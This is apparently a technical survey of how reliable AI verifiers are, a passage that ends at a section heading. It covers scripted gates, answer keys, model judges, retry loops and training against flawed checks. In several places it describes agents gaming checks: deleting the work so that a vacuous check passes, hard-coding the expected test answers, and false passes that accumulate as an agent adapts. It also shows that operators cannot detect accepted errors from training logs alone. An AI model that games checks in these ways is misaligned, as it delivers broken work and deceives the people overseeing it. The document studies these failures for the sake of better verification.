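After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 defective files, 171 damaged by programs and 38 by AI agents. They also refused none of the 62 harmless variants. When a verifier accepts none of n defective files, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion, is

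z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For n = 209 this gives 1.8%. The formula assumes that the 209 defects are a random sample of the defects that will reach the gates, but they were not. All 171 mechanical defects were made by emptying a file, leaving only blank space in it or replacing its contents with filler, and the team had repaired the gates until they caught the defects in the collection. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore call the result saturation, meaning that the collection could reveal no more faults in these gates, though other defects might still get through.

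They then froze the gates and applied new operations that removed a file's content but kept its structure, leaving headings with no text beneath them or functions that did nothing. The gates accepted 21 of 67 such files. The team reviewed all 21 and found seven acceptable. For example, one requirement bans fixed waiting times in tests, and deleting the body of a test also deletes the wait. Excluding those seven leaves 14 false accepts in 60 files, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14.4% to 35.4%.

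Three of the 14 were caused by a flaw the team had already found and fixed in another gate. That gate, which checked operating instructions, had accepted a document with seven required headings and nothing under them. The team didn't fix the gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing terms. The original operations could not have revealed the flaw, because they destroyed the headings too.

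Both percentages measure how often the gates accept defective files, not what share of their passes are wrong. The 23.3% applies only to these gates and to files hollowed out in these particular ways, which agents may seldom submit, and it comes from a single team's checks. But the same frozen gates had scored 0% on the old defects, so someone who saw only that figure would have greatly overestimated them. A low measured error rate is convincing only if the defects used to test the verifier were not also used to fix it.

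### Checks that can pass anything

Ten of the 14 false accepts came from vacuous checks, which pass when the work they examine is missing or empty. An agent can pass such a check on its first attempt by deleting the work.

In one of the shipped loops, an agent had to repair a set of accounts that didn't balance. The loop's gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty set of accounts passes, since its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but no check enforced this. Reviewers miss this kind of fault because each condition is sensible on its own.

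A verifier can also pass a document because its own search finds nothing to check. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a list of known law reports and verified every citation that matched. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", it passed the document. "F.3d" wasn't on the list, so the search found no citations to verify. Fabricated citations are especially likely to name a source missing from such a list, so the gate was least reliable on the citations it was meant to catch.

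The remedy is for the verifier to check first that the work exists and, ideally, that it meets a minimum amount. The accounting gate now records the original transactions and fails if any disappear. Setting that minimum too high would make the verifier reject acceptable work, so someone still has to judge how much is enough.

A check can also be faulty because it is self-attested. Suppose a check extracts a property f(s) from a subject s and applies a test Q to it, so that the verdict is Q(f(s)). The check is self-attested if the subject controls the value of f(s), whether or not it really has the property. This fault needs a different remedy, because requiring the work to exist doesn't help when nothing is missing.

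Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the test for their own installer kept passing while the installer failed for users. The test replaced the computer's Python installation with a stand-in that always reported a successful install, but many real systems refuse that kind of install. Their rule for avoiding the problem is "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". They rewrote the test based on the order in which the installer tries different locations, and the old installer failed five of the seven new cases.

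Two AI agents working as outside auditors found this case and two others, in parts of the software that shared no code. The planted defects could not have revealed any of them, because those defects were only in the agent's files and these faults were in the code that reads the files. Three cases don't establish an error rate, but they show that even a large collection of defective work leaves part of the certifying layer untested.

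### Benchmark tests and answer keys

Public benchmarks rely on the same kinds of check, so errors in their tests cause errors in the published scores. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, which showed that a program rewarded by a benchmark was wrong, is designed to catch errors that fixed tests miss. One language model turns the task description into a list of required checks without seeing the agent's own account of its work, so an agent can't narrow the goal to passing the tests it was given. A second model looks for a situation that would pass every check and still fail the task, or complete the task and still fail a check. Other models run the checks in a copy of the finished environment and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the evidence, and a check that crashes or can't run never counts in the agent's favour.

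A test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, measured how well the system picks the best of five recorded runs. The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, because on the other 53 the five runs had all passed or all failed. The system ranked a passing run first on 30 of the 36. A judge built on the same language model, which scored the transcripts, did so on 24. Of that judge's 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so most of them barely distinguished the runs.

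Two features of the evaluation make the 30 hard to interpret. A task counted as a success if a passing run was among the top-ranked ones, and the system's rankings can produce ties, so some successes may not reflect a clear choice. The benchmark's own tests also decided which runs had passed, so any disagreement with them counted as an error by the system, even though its results elsewhere had shown that such tests can be fooled.

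For questions with a single short answer, an answer key takes less work to create than a test suite and is usually reliable about the answer itself, but it doesn't check how the model reached that answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model solved a hard science or mathematics problem correctly by a shortcut, such as guessing or trial and error, instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct were reached this way. The rate was 2.2% on ordinary mathematics problems and 28.3% on Olympiad problems.

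Excluding answers that came from such a shortcut can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly and Kimi-K3 46.9%. When Ren and colleagues excluded the shortcut answers, GPT-5.5 fell to 38.0% and Kimi-K3 to 41.7%.

These figures depend on another verifier, a panel of language models that looks for shortcuts. Ren and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with expert labels on 300 solutions. The panel found only 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had found, so they describe their figures as lower bounds. It also flagged solutions that the experts considered sound, which must account for about a third of its flags, given the published rates. The two kinds of error nearly cancel overall (the panel flagged 32.4% of the solutions and the experts 35.2%), but they may not cancel for each model.

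An answer reached by a shortcut can still be provably right. One problem in the study asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory. Every whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the matching product proves the answer, although it isn't evidence that the model can do number theory. Other shortcuts provide neither proof nor evidence of that ability, as when a model extends a pattern from a few cases to a general formula and the answer key happens to confirm it. On a new problem without a key, the same method would give no reason to trust the result.

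### Model judges and hybrids

A model judge can assess answers in forms that a script wasn't written to handle. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges on eight benchmarks. Each judge saw a question, a model's answer and the reference answer, and judged whether the model's answer was correct. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The top judges reached 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

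Longer reasoning did not reliably make the judges more accurate. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better when they gave a verdict in at most ten tokens (pieces of words) than when they could reason at length. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 did better with the longer limit. It raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 71% to 95% on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. A judge that is good at right-or-wrong verdicts may still be poor at grading quality. Phi-4, for example, ranked only ninth when the judges scored open-ended conversations.

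A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it tends to accept wrong answers. The answers in the study came from two models that solved 95.45% and 82.49% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore be about 89% accurate on that benchmark while catching no errors. Suppose another judge is 95% accurate on 1,000 answers, of which 890 are correct, so it makes 50 mistakes. It accepts 45% of the wrong answers if all 50 mistakes are false accepts, but none of them if all 50 are false rejects. Anyone building an agent system therefore needs to know the judge's false-accept rate as well as its accuracy.

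Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, report the share of passes that are right, which is the figure someone relying on a pass most directly needs. Their system approved answers to 105 of 185 expert-level problems and declined to certify the other 80. Of the 105 approved answers, 96 were correct, a precision of 91.4% (95% interval 84.5% to 95.4%). Precision also depends on how many of the proposed answers were right. On 65 graduate-level science questions from another benchmark, precision was 97.1%, though with so few questions the interval extends down to 85.1%.

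The system works by making each change in an argument visible. A language model rewrites a proposed solution as a series of states, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, where each state lists what the argument has established so far. Every step needs a stated justification, which may be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Model judges then check each step separately against the rule

Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ),

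where Δ is the set of changes between two states and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the justification eᵢ permits. Say a solution divides both sides of an equation by x. This is valid only if x isn't zero. In ordinary prose the assumption can pass unnoticed, but here it has to appear as an entry in the list, and a judge can ask what justifies it.

Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that this format would help judges find hidden assumptions and invented citations, but would make no difference for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. They then planted errors in 95 proofs. Judges using the format caught 94.7% of them, against 83.2% for judges who assessed each proof as a whole. Most of the gap came from hidden assumptions, which judges caught 90.6% of the time with the format and 62.5% without it. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems, as predicted.

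On the original problems, however, the format did not clearly improve precision. Ordinary judges that approved as many answers were right about as often, although they made their mistakes on different problems. The main practical gain is a record in which a person can challenge a particular step. Some errors don't show up in such a record. If the first state misreads "at most" as "at least", every later step can be properly justified and the answer will still be wrong. A separate judge compares the first state with the problem text, but it can miss subtle misreadings, much as a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong formal statement.

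Other hybrids use a model to read the evidence and a program to check the logic. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts facts from the record of an agent's actions, and a solver, a program for checking logical conditions, decides whether they satisfy the rules. In one example, an agent plans a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a rule that the hotel booking must start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The solver confirms that the $750 total is within the budget but rejects the trip because the hotel booking starts a day early. If the model had extracted the wrong arrival date, the solver would have applied the rules correctly to a false fact.

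Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over plain model judges on three benchmarks of agent behaviour. But the verdicts they treated as correct came from a majority vote of three leading language models, each of which reviewed every run three times. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. The results therefore measure agreement with a more expensive set of judges, and an error shared by the panel and the judge would count as a correct verdict.

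| Verifier | What a pass certifies | Measured errors | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Very few serious bugs for years, then a short spike in 2026; no error rate | Whether the statement says what people meant |
| Scripted check | The work meets the conditions in the script | After repairs, accepted 0 of 209 planted defects; then 14 of 60 from a new family | Conditions that nobody wrote down, and faults in the machinery around the check |
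| Answer key | The final answer matches the reference | 8.2–44.1% of credited answers came from a shortcut, according to an imperfect detector | How the model reached the answer |
| Small model judge with the reference answer | The judge considers the answer correct | The best judge was wrong 10.45% of the time | What the reference omits |
| Step-by-step model judges | The judges accept the justification for every step | 9 of 105 certified answers were wrong | A misreading of the problem at the start |
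| Agents that derive and run checks | The checks they derived hold in the finished environment | Ranked a passing run first, or tied for first, on 30 of 36 tasks with mixed results | Requirements that the agents failed to derive |
| Model with a logic solver | The extracted facts satisfy the stated rules | Measured only against a vote of other models | Facts that the model missed or got wrong |

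## What happens to verifier errors when an agent keeps trying?

An error rate describes a single verdict, but an agent in a loop may collect dozens of verdicts before it stops. The simplest case is an agent and a verifier that both stay the same throughout, with no training in response to the verdicts. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, a the verifier's false-accept rate and b its false-reject rate. The verifier receives a correct attempt and accepts it with probability p(1 − b), and receives a wrong one and accepts it with probability (1 − p)a. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

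p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones. If the agent gets 30% of its attempts right, about 89% of the accepted work is correct. If it gets only 5% right, the share falls to about 49%.

The formula is easier to apply as odds. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is correct are p/(1 − p), and a pass multiplies them by (1 − b)/a, which is 18 in this example. Many real verifiers do worse. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), which tests verifiers for agents that operate websites, direct judgments by a model had a multiplier of about 3, while checks written as programs had a multiplier of about 22. In *TeamBench* (2026), verifier agents accepted 49.4% of incomplete work, which gives a multiplier below 2.

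### Retrying until something passes

Now let the agent try again after every rejection and stop at the first pass. Write s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a for the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt. The loop reaches attempt k only if the verifier has rejected the k − 1 before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). Adding up the chances of a false accept at each attempt gives the probability of ending with an accepted error within n attempts:

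[(1 − p)a / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^n].

Putting p(1 − b) in place of (1 − p)a gives the probability of ending with correct work. With the same verifier as before, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Agent right 30% of the time | Agent right 5% of the time | Task the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% correct, 3.5% accepted error | 4.5% correct, 4.75% accepted error | 5% accepted error |
| 10 | 86% correct, 11% accepted error | 30% correct, 32% accepted error | 40% accepted error |
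| 20 | 89% correct, 11% accepted error | 42% correct, 44% accepted error | 64% accepted error |
| No limit | 89% correct, 11% accepted error | 49% correct, 51% accepted error | 100% accepted error |

The last column is the most worrying because the log of such a run shows a series of failures followed by a pass, just as it would if the agent had finally solved the task.

These figures assume that each new wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing. Tests usually give the same verdict for the same program, so an agent that submits one wrong program twenty times still has only a 5% chance of a false pass. The errors may also be concentrated in a few tasks. If 5% of tasks have tests that accept anything and the rest have perfect tests, the average false-accept rate is 5%, but making twenty attempts at each impossible task produces false passes on only 5% of those tasks. The 64% figure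 applies when an agent keeps submitting different wrong programs and every task's tests have gaps.

### The ceiling on resampling

More attempts make a pass more likely but no more trustworthy. In the table, 89% of the first agent's accepted work is correct, whether it gets one attempt or unlimited attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first stated this ceiling clearly. An agent with an 89% ceiling can never match a stronger agent that gets 90% of tasks right on its first attempt, however much computing time it has.

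Stroebl and colleagues studied verifier errors on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same exercises as a stand-in for ground truth. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites than stronger models did. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. For example, one exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list, and an accepted program also cut decimals down to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

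In practice, later passes are more likely to be false than earlier ones because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so the tasks still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% success rate, and the rest are hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. A first attempt produces a correct pass 56% of the time and a false pass 11% of the time. For tasks still open after one rejection, the figures for the next attempt are 26% and 19%. After two rejections they are 15% and 21%, so a third attempt is more likely to produce a false pass than a correct one.

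The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a false pass does compared with the benefit of a correct one. When the harm was set at four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the experiment. When the harm was high enough, it was best not to try at all. When it was low, the best limit for the Code Llama models was much higher. The models are old and the exercises easy by current standards, but the argument depends only on the three rates.

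*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general form of the retry formula above and uses it to plan how many attempts and checks to run within a fixed budget. On public data covering seven benchmarks, the plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. In the same data, Llama-3-8B solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer 96% of the time, but the actual figure was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On problems like these, further attempts mostly add opportunities for a false pass.

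The number of false passes depends on how the verifier's errors are spread across problems. On CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, Iyengar found that the public tests had a false-accept rate of zero for most problems and a much higher rate for a few. Using the average rate in the retry formula would overestimate the number of false passes on most problems and underestimate it on the rest.

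Iyengar also reports replicating the link that Stroebl and colleagues found between a model's ability and its false positives, but the two results measure different things. In Iyengar's results, HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had found that weak models' accepted programs were wrong more often than strong models'. Both can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests rejected no correct programs, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

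The false-accept rate depends on both the verifier and the agent, so a rate measured for a test suite on one model's mistakes may not hold for that model's successor. For reward models, which give a score instead of a pass or fail, Iyengar removed the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator by resetting the passing score for each, but a fixed test suite has no such setting.

### Checking one attempt several times

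Checking the same attempt repeatedly can raise the ceiling on the share of accepted work that is correct. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that if an attempt must pass t checks whose errors are independent, the multiplier rises from (1 − b)/a to its t-th power. With two checks, the multiplier rises from 18 to 324. For the agent that is right 5% of the time, the correct share of accepted work rises from 49% to about 94%. More work is also rejected, so the expected number of attempts before a pass rises from about 11 to 23.

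Judges with independent errors are hard to find. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges believe, including their shared mistakes. It lowers the ceiling on accuracy whenever it raises false accepts by a larger factor than correct ones. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, the same majority vote raised the share of correct results by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question.

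Rerunning a check until it passes raises the false-accept rate, whereas requiring every check to pass lowers it. Some tests are flaky, meaning that their results on the same program vary with things like timing or a slow network. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a pipeline which reruns such tests without recording the attempts fills its accepted work with programs that passed by luck. Suppose the false-accept rate is again 5% and the false-reject rate 10%, each run is an independent draw, and one pass in three runs is enough. The false-accept rate then rises to 14%, the multiplier drops from 18 to 7, and the first agent's accepted work goes from 89% to 75% correct. The paper proposes recording each rerun against the exact version of the program, so that a reader can see how many runs a pass required.

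### When feedback reveals the verifier's blind spots

Coding agents revise their work in response to error messages, so each attempt depends on the earlier verdicts. If the payroll agent learns the expected pay of all three test employees from the failures, it may find the right overtime rule, or it may write a program that handles only those three people. This feedback can therefore raise both p and a.

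Suppose it raises both from 5% to 20%, with b still at 10%. The verifier then accepts 34% of attempts instead of 9%, but the share of accepted work that is correct rises only from 49% to 53%.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) gives a small example from code that configures cloud servers. Each program had to pass a validation check, a planning check and a policy check. When GPT-4o repaired its programs using the reported failures, failures at the first two checks fell from 46 to 15, while failures at the policy check rose from 9 to 14. Some programs that stopped failing the earlier checks still broke the policy rules, and a verifier without the policy check would have accepted them.

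A verifier can also give bad advice. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on 696 questions about medical images, passing the verifier's verdict and explanation back to the model for five turns. By the fifth turn, the verifier had accepted a wrong answer at least once in 75.9% to 98.5% of the runs that began with a wrong answer, depending on the model. Accuracy fell for five of the six models, by up to 17.2 percentage points. For those five, revision spoiled more correct answers than it fixed. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of code for drawing diagrams, found that the same verifier helped with some generators and hindered with others, and it recommends measuring a verifier's decisions and advice separately, both inside the loop.

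Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, make the general point that a verifier which is reliable on isolated submissions can accumulate false accepts when an agent adapts to it. They propose a stopping rule that limits the damage. In its simplest form, the operator chooses an acceptable error probability α and gives each round t a share γ_t of it, with the shares adding up to 1. Labelled past runs turn the verifier's scores into a number E_t whose average is at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. The loop accepts a proposal only if

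E_t ≥ 1 / (αγ_t).

A nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches 1/(αγ_t) with probability at most αγ_t. Adding these bounds over all rounds shows that the probability of ever accepting a wrong proposal is at most α. This doesn't require the rounds to be independent, so the bound holds however the agent adapts.

The rule is strict. With 50 rounds, equal shares and α at 10%, E_t must reach 500. Hegazy and colleagues therefore loosen it using further labelled runs. In a simulation where high scores gradually stopped indicating correctness, the loosened rule had an average error of 8.2%, below the 10% target. The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same process as the past ones, so a change of agent or task would invalidate it.

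### Chains of accepted steps

The earlier example of a twenty-step chain assumed that only 2% of steps contained an accepted error. If each accepted step is instead 89% likely to be correct, and errors are again independent, even a ten-step chain is entirely correct only about 30% of the time. Harder steps lower this figure disproportionately. If the agent's success rate per attempt is 30% on nine of the steps but only 5% on the tenth, the figure drops to 16%.

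Zhao and colleagues state the assumptions behind this calculation. If every accepted step has the same chance q of being wrong, given that all earlier steps were right, an n-step chain contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. They tested a version without a verifier on 16-step arithmetic chains, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its error rate of about 4.9% per step implied that 44.8% of chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did. The average rate predicted the total fairly well, but the error rate varied sharply from one state of the chain to another, so a constant-rate model did not fit the detailed data. When an exact program checked every fourth step and sent the agent back after a failure, only one chain in 100 failed.

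When steps share a cause of error, a flawless chain is more likely, but failures are harder to detect by comparing steps. Suppose all ten payroll steps rely on one reading of the holiday rule, and that reading is the only source of error. The steps are then all right or all wrong together, so the chance of a flawless chain is 89%, rather than the 30% expected if errors were independent. But when the chain fails, every step is wrong, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

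An early error can also make later ones more likely. This affects how far errors spread and whether anyone notices them, but not the chance of a flawless chain, which the first error has already ruled out. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false facts at the start of chains of agents. A false number became part of a calculation, then of a written account, and finally of an approved conclusion. The probability that the error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 48.3% at the second.

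### Corrections that arrive late

In the cases so far, the agent waits for the verdict before taking its next step. But agents working in parallel may use each other's claims while the verifier is still checking them. Until the verdict arrives, they treat every claim as accepted, so the false-accept rate is effectively 100%.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models what happens when the correction finally arrives. Each agent's belief has an error, measured as a distance above or below the truth. In every round the agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and a verifier pushes them back towards the truth based on the error δ rounds ago. For each independent pattern of error across the team, this becomes

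x_(t+1) = m·x_t − β·x_(t−δ),

where x_t is the error in round t, m is the fraction that survives the exchange between agents, and β is the strength of the correction. When m is close to 1, errors die out only if β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). That limit is 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two and about 0.28 for five.

Above the limit, the verifier keeps correcting an error that the agents have already fixed. For example, with m = 1, a delay of two rounds and β = 0.8, an error that has stood at 1 for three rounds swings to −1.56, then to 2.15, and the swings keep growing. With β = 0.4, the error shrinks towards zero. A slower verifier therefore has to make smaller corrections, even if they all point towards the truth. If some agents keep supplying false claims, a constant error remains even below the limit.

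There is limited evidence that real agents behave like this. Itkin gave six models eight numerical questions and instructed them to follow delayed corrections calculated by a separate program. Five of the six showed clearly larger swings when the delay was longer. This confirms that agents can pass on an imposed correction, but not that ordinary fact-checking works the same way. In a larger study of 400 factual questions, the agents abstained so often that the results could not show whether delay made errors swing more or less.

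### When another attempt is worth making

Retries are common because they often work. In *Verifier-First Evaluation*, a small Qwen model passed all three checks on 45.7% of tasks with one attempt and on 62.9% with up to four. Work that passes the checks can still be wrong, but a large gain in the pass rate can reflect more correct work. In the retry table, ten attempts raise the first agent's chance of delivering correct work from 27% to 86%, and the chance of an accepted error from 3.5% to 11%.

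The condition for a further attempt to pay depends on the costs. Let a correct pass be worth 1, an accepted error cost C, and giving up be worth 0, and ignore the cost of computing. Let p_k be the probability that attempt k is correct given that the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones, and let a and b be the error rates on the tasks still open. Attempt k then gains more than it loses on average exactly when

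p_k(1 − b) > C(1 − p_k)a, or equivalently a/(1 − b) < p_k / [C(1 − p_k)].

With b at 10% and C at 1, an agent whose next attempt has a 30% chance of success can tolerate a false-accept rate of up to 39%. At a 5% chance, the limit is 4.7%, which the verifier in the example slightly exceeds. If an accepted error does four times as much harm as a correct pass does good, so that C is 4, the limits fall to 9.6% and 1.2%. If an accepted error is no worse than giving up, so that C is 0, another attempt can't hurt. Much of the disagreement about retries stems from differences in C and in how quickly p_k falls as the easy tasks drop out.

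When false accepts are very rare, a modest number of retries does little harm. Iyengar proves that over n attempts, a verifier's false accepts reduce the chance of ending with correct work by at most n times its average false-accept rate, compared with a verifier that has the same false rejects but no false accepts. At a rate of 0.1%, the reduction over ten attempts is at most one percentage point. Even for the agent that is right only 5% of the time, the chance of an accepted error within ten attempts is then about 0.8%, instead of 32%.

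A much weaker verifier can still be useful if the agent doesn't retry. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes a final check on 229 runs of a shop's customer-service agent. The verifier rejected 83 of the 137 wrong runs and 16 of the 92 correct ones, which cut false passes from 57% of all runs to 21%. If the agent had retried until a run passed, with the same rates on each attempt, false passes would have risen to about 40%.

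## Does training against a verifier lead towards the truth or towards the verifier?

A retry loop without training leaves the agent unchanged, but in training each verdict changes what the model produces next, so the verifier's errors affect the work it later checks. Training against even a flawed verifier often helps at first, because the verifier usually has information the model lacks. With enough training, the model can also learn the verifier's mistakes.

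### Filtering and retraining

The simplest way to train against a verifier doesn't need reinforcement learning. A model generates data, the verifier discards whatever it doesn't accept, and the model retrains on the rest. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this loop for linear regression, where the truth is a list of numbers θ* and the distance between the model and the truth is easy to calculate. The data follow

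y = x·θ* + noise,

where x is a list of known inputs and y is the outcome. The model first estimates θ* from a small set of real data. In each later round it uses its current estimate to invent new outcomes. The verifier has its own opinion of θ*, centred on a value θ_c, and accepts a data point if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, σ_c allows for noise, and a smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The verifier outputs only yes or no and never reveals θ_c. The model then makes a new estimate from the accepted points alone.

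Suppose θ* is a single number, 1.0, the model's first estimate is 0.6, and the verifier's centre is 1.2. The invented outcomes scatter around 0.6. The verifier accepts the higher ones more often because they are closer to 1.2, so the next estimate is higher than 0.6.

Filtering with a verifier usually helps because an estimate based on little real data varies a lot from sample to sample. The filter reduces this random error by pulling all the possible estimates towards the same point, but it adds a systematic error if that point is wrong. Yi and colleagues prove that one round improves the estimate if the verifier's bias is small enough and enough data pass the filter.

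The pull continues after the estimate reaches the truth. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's centre, the example goes like this:

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the verifier's centre | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Limit | 1.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

A looser filter that closed only a fifth of the remaining distance to 1.2 each round would move the estimate just past the truth in the fifth round, to about 1.003, but the estimate would eventually settle at the same error of 0.2. The verdicts can't be used to decide when to stop, because the acceptance rate keeps rising until the estimate reaches 1.2.

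Yi and colleagues prove that, in the general case, the estimate's expected squared distance from θ_c after k rounds is at most ρ^(2k) times its starting value, for some ρ below 1, plus a sampling-noise term that vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The verifier's strictness affects ρ, and so how fast the estimate converges, but the estimate always converges to θ_c, which equals the truth only if the verifier has no bias. Without a verifier, each round only adds sampling noise.

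In a simulation with a biased verifier, the estimate converged to the verifier's centre over 60 rounds, and a stricter filter made it converge faster. The team also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, selected the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit for retraining. After 40 rounds the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed, and without any verifier the images got much worse.

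The third experiment repeatedly retrained a small language model on the 12.5% of its news summaries that best matched the reference summaries. The model's score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no real improvement. Because the verifier had access to the reference summaries, the experiment confirms the early gain but can't show convergence to a wrong centre. The image results are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm it, since Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau there partly to the limited variety of 500 images and partly to the verifier rejecting digits that are hard to generate.

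### When reward rises and correctness falls

Reinforcement learning directly pushes the model to produce whatever the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues divide a model's possible responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assume for simplicity that the verifier never rejects correct work. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correct responses then make up p(1 − q) of the output, and accepted errors pq.

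Suppose that during training the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 70%, while the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The average reward rises by 20 percentage points, but accepted correct work falls from 45% to 35% of all output, and accepted errors grow from 5% to 35%.

Moya and colleagues show that correct output falls as reward rises whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

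The right side is the correct work gained from higher acceptance, and the left side is the correct work lost because a smaller share of the accepted work is correct. In the example, higher acceptance would have added 18 points of correct output if that share had stayed the same (0.9 × 20), but the drop in the share removed 28 points (0.7 × 40).

They also derive a condition for q to grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. The wrong share grows exactly when

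(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted work, so a larger share reinforces them more strongly. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. In the payroll example, learning to match the expected pay of the three test employees might have this effect, because a program that handles only those three also matches it. The first term can also be negative, and may then outweigh the second.

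The initial share of errors in the work a verifier accepts can therefore determine whether training increases correct output. In a simulated decision problem, correct output rose when that share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

### What the training log cannot reveal

An operator can see p in the training log but not q. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the log can reliably recover q, even if the log contains every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and update.

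The proof compares a situation in which every accepted payroll program is correct with one in which some of the same programs are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, and training depends only on those verdicts, so any given log is equally likely in both. An alarm that uses only the log therefore goes off equally often in both, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

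Knowing that some accepted programs are wrong doesn't show which ones. Suppose the verifier accepts programs A and B, and exactly one of them is correct. The log is the same in either case, so any method of labelling A from the log will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. An automatic correction that makes A more likely and B less likely has the same problem, because it reduces errors if A is correct but suppresses correct work if B is. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help. Neither do penalties that keep the model close to its starting point, since they contain no information about correctness.

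These results rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is. An engineer can still read the log, notice a program with three salaries hard-coded into it, and recognize that the verifier accepted an error. But this requires knowing what the program is for, and the verdicts don't contain that information.

### Using audits to correct the training

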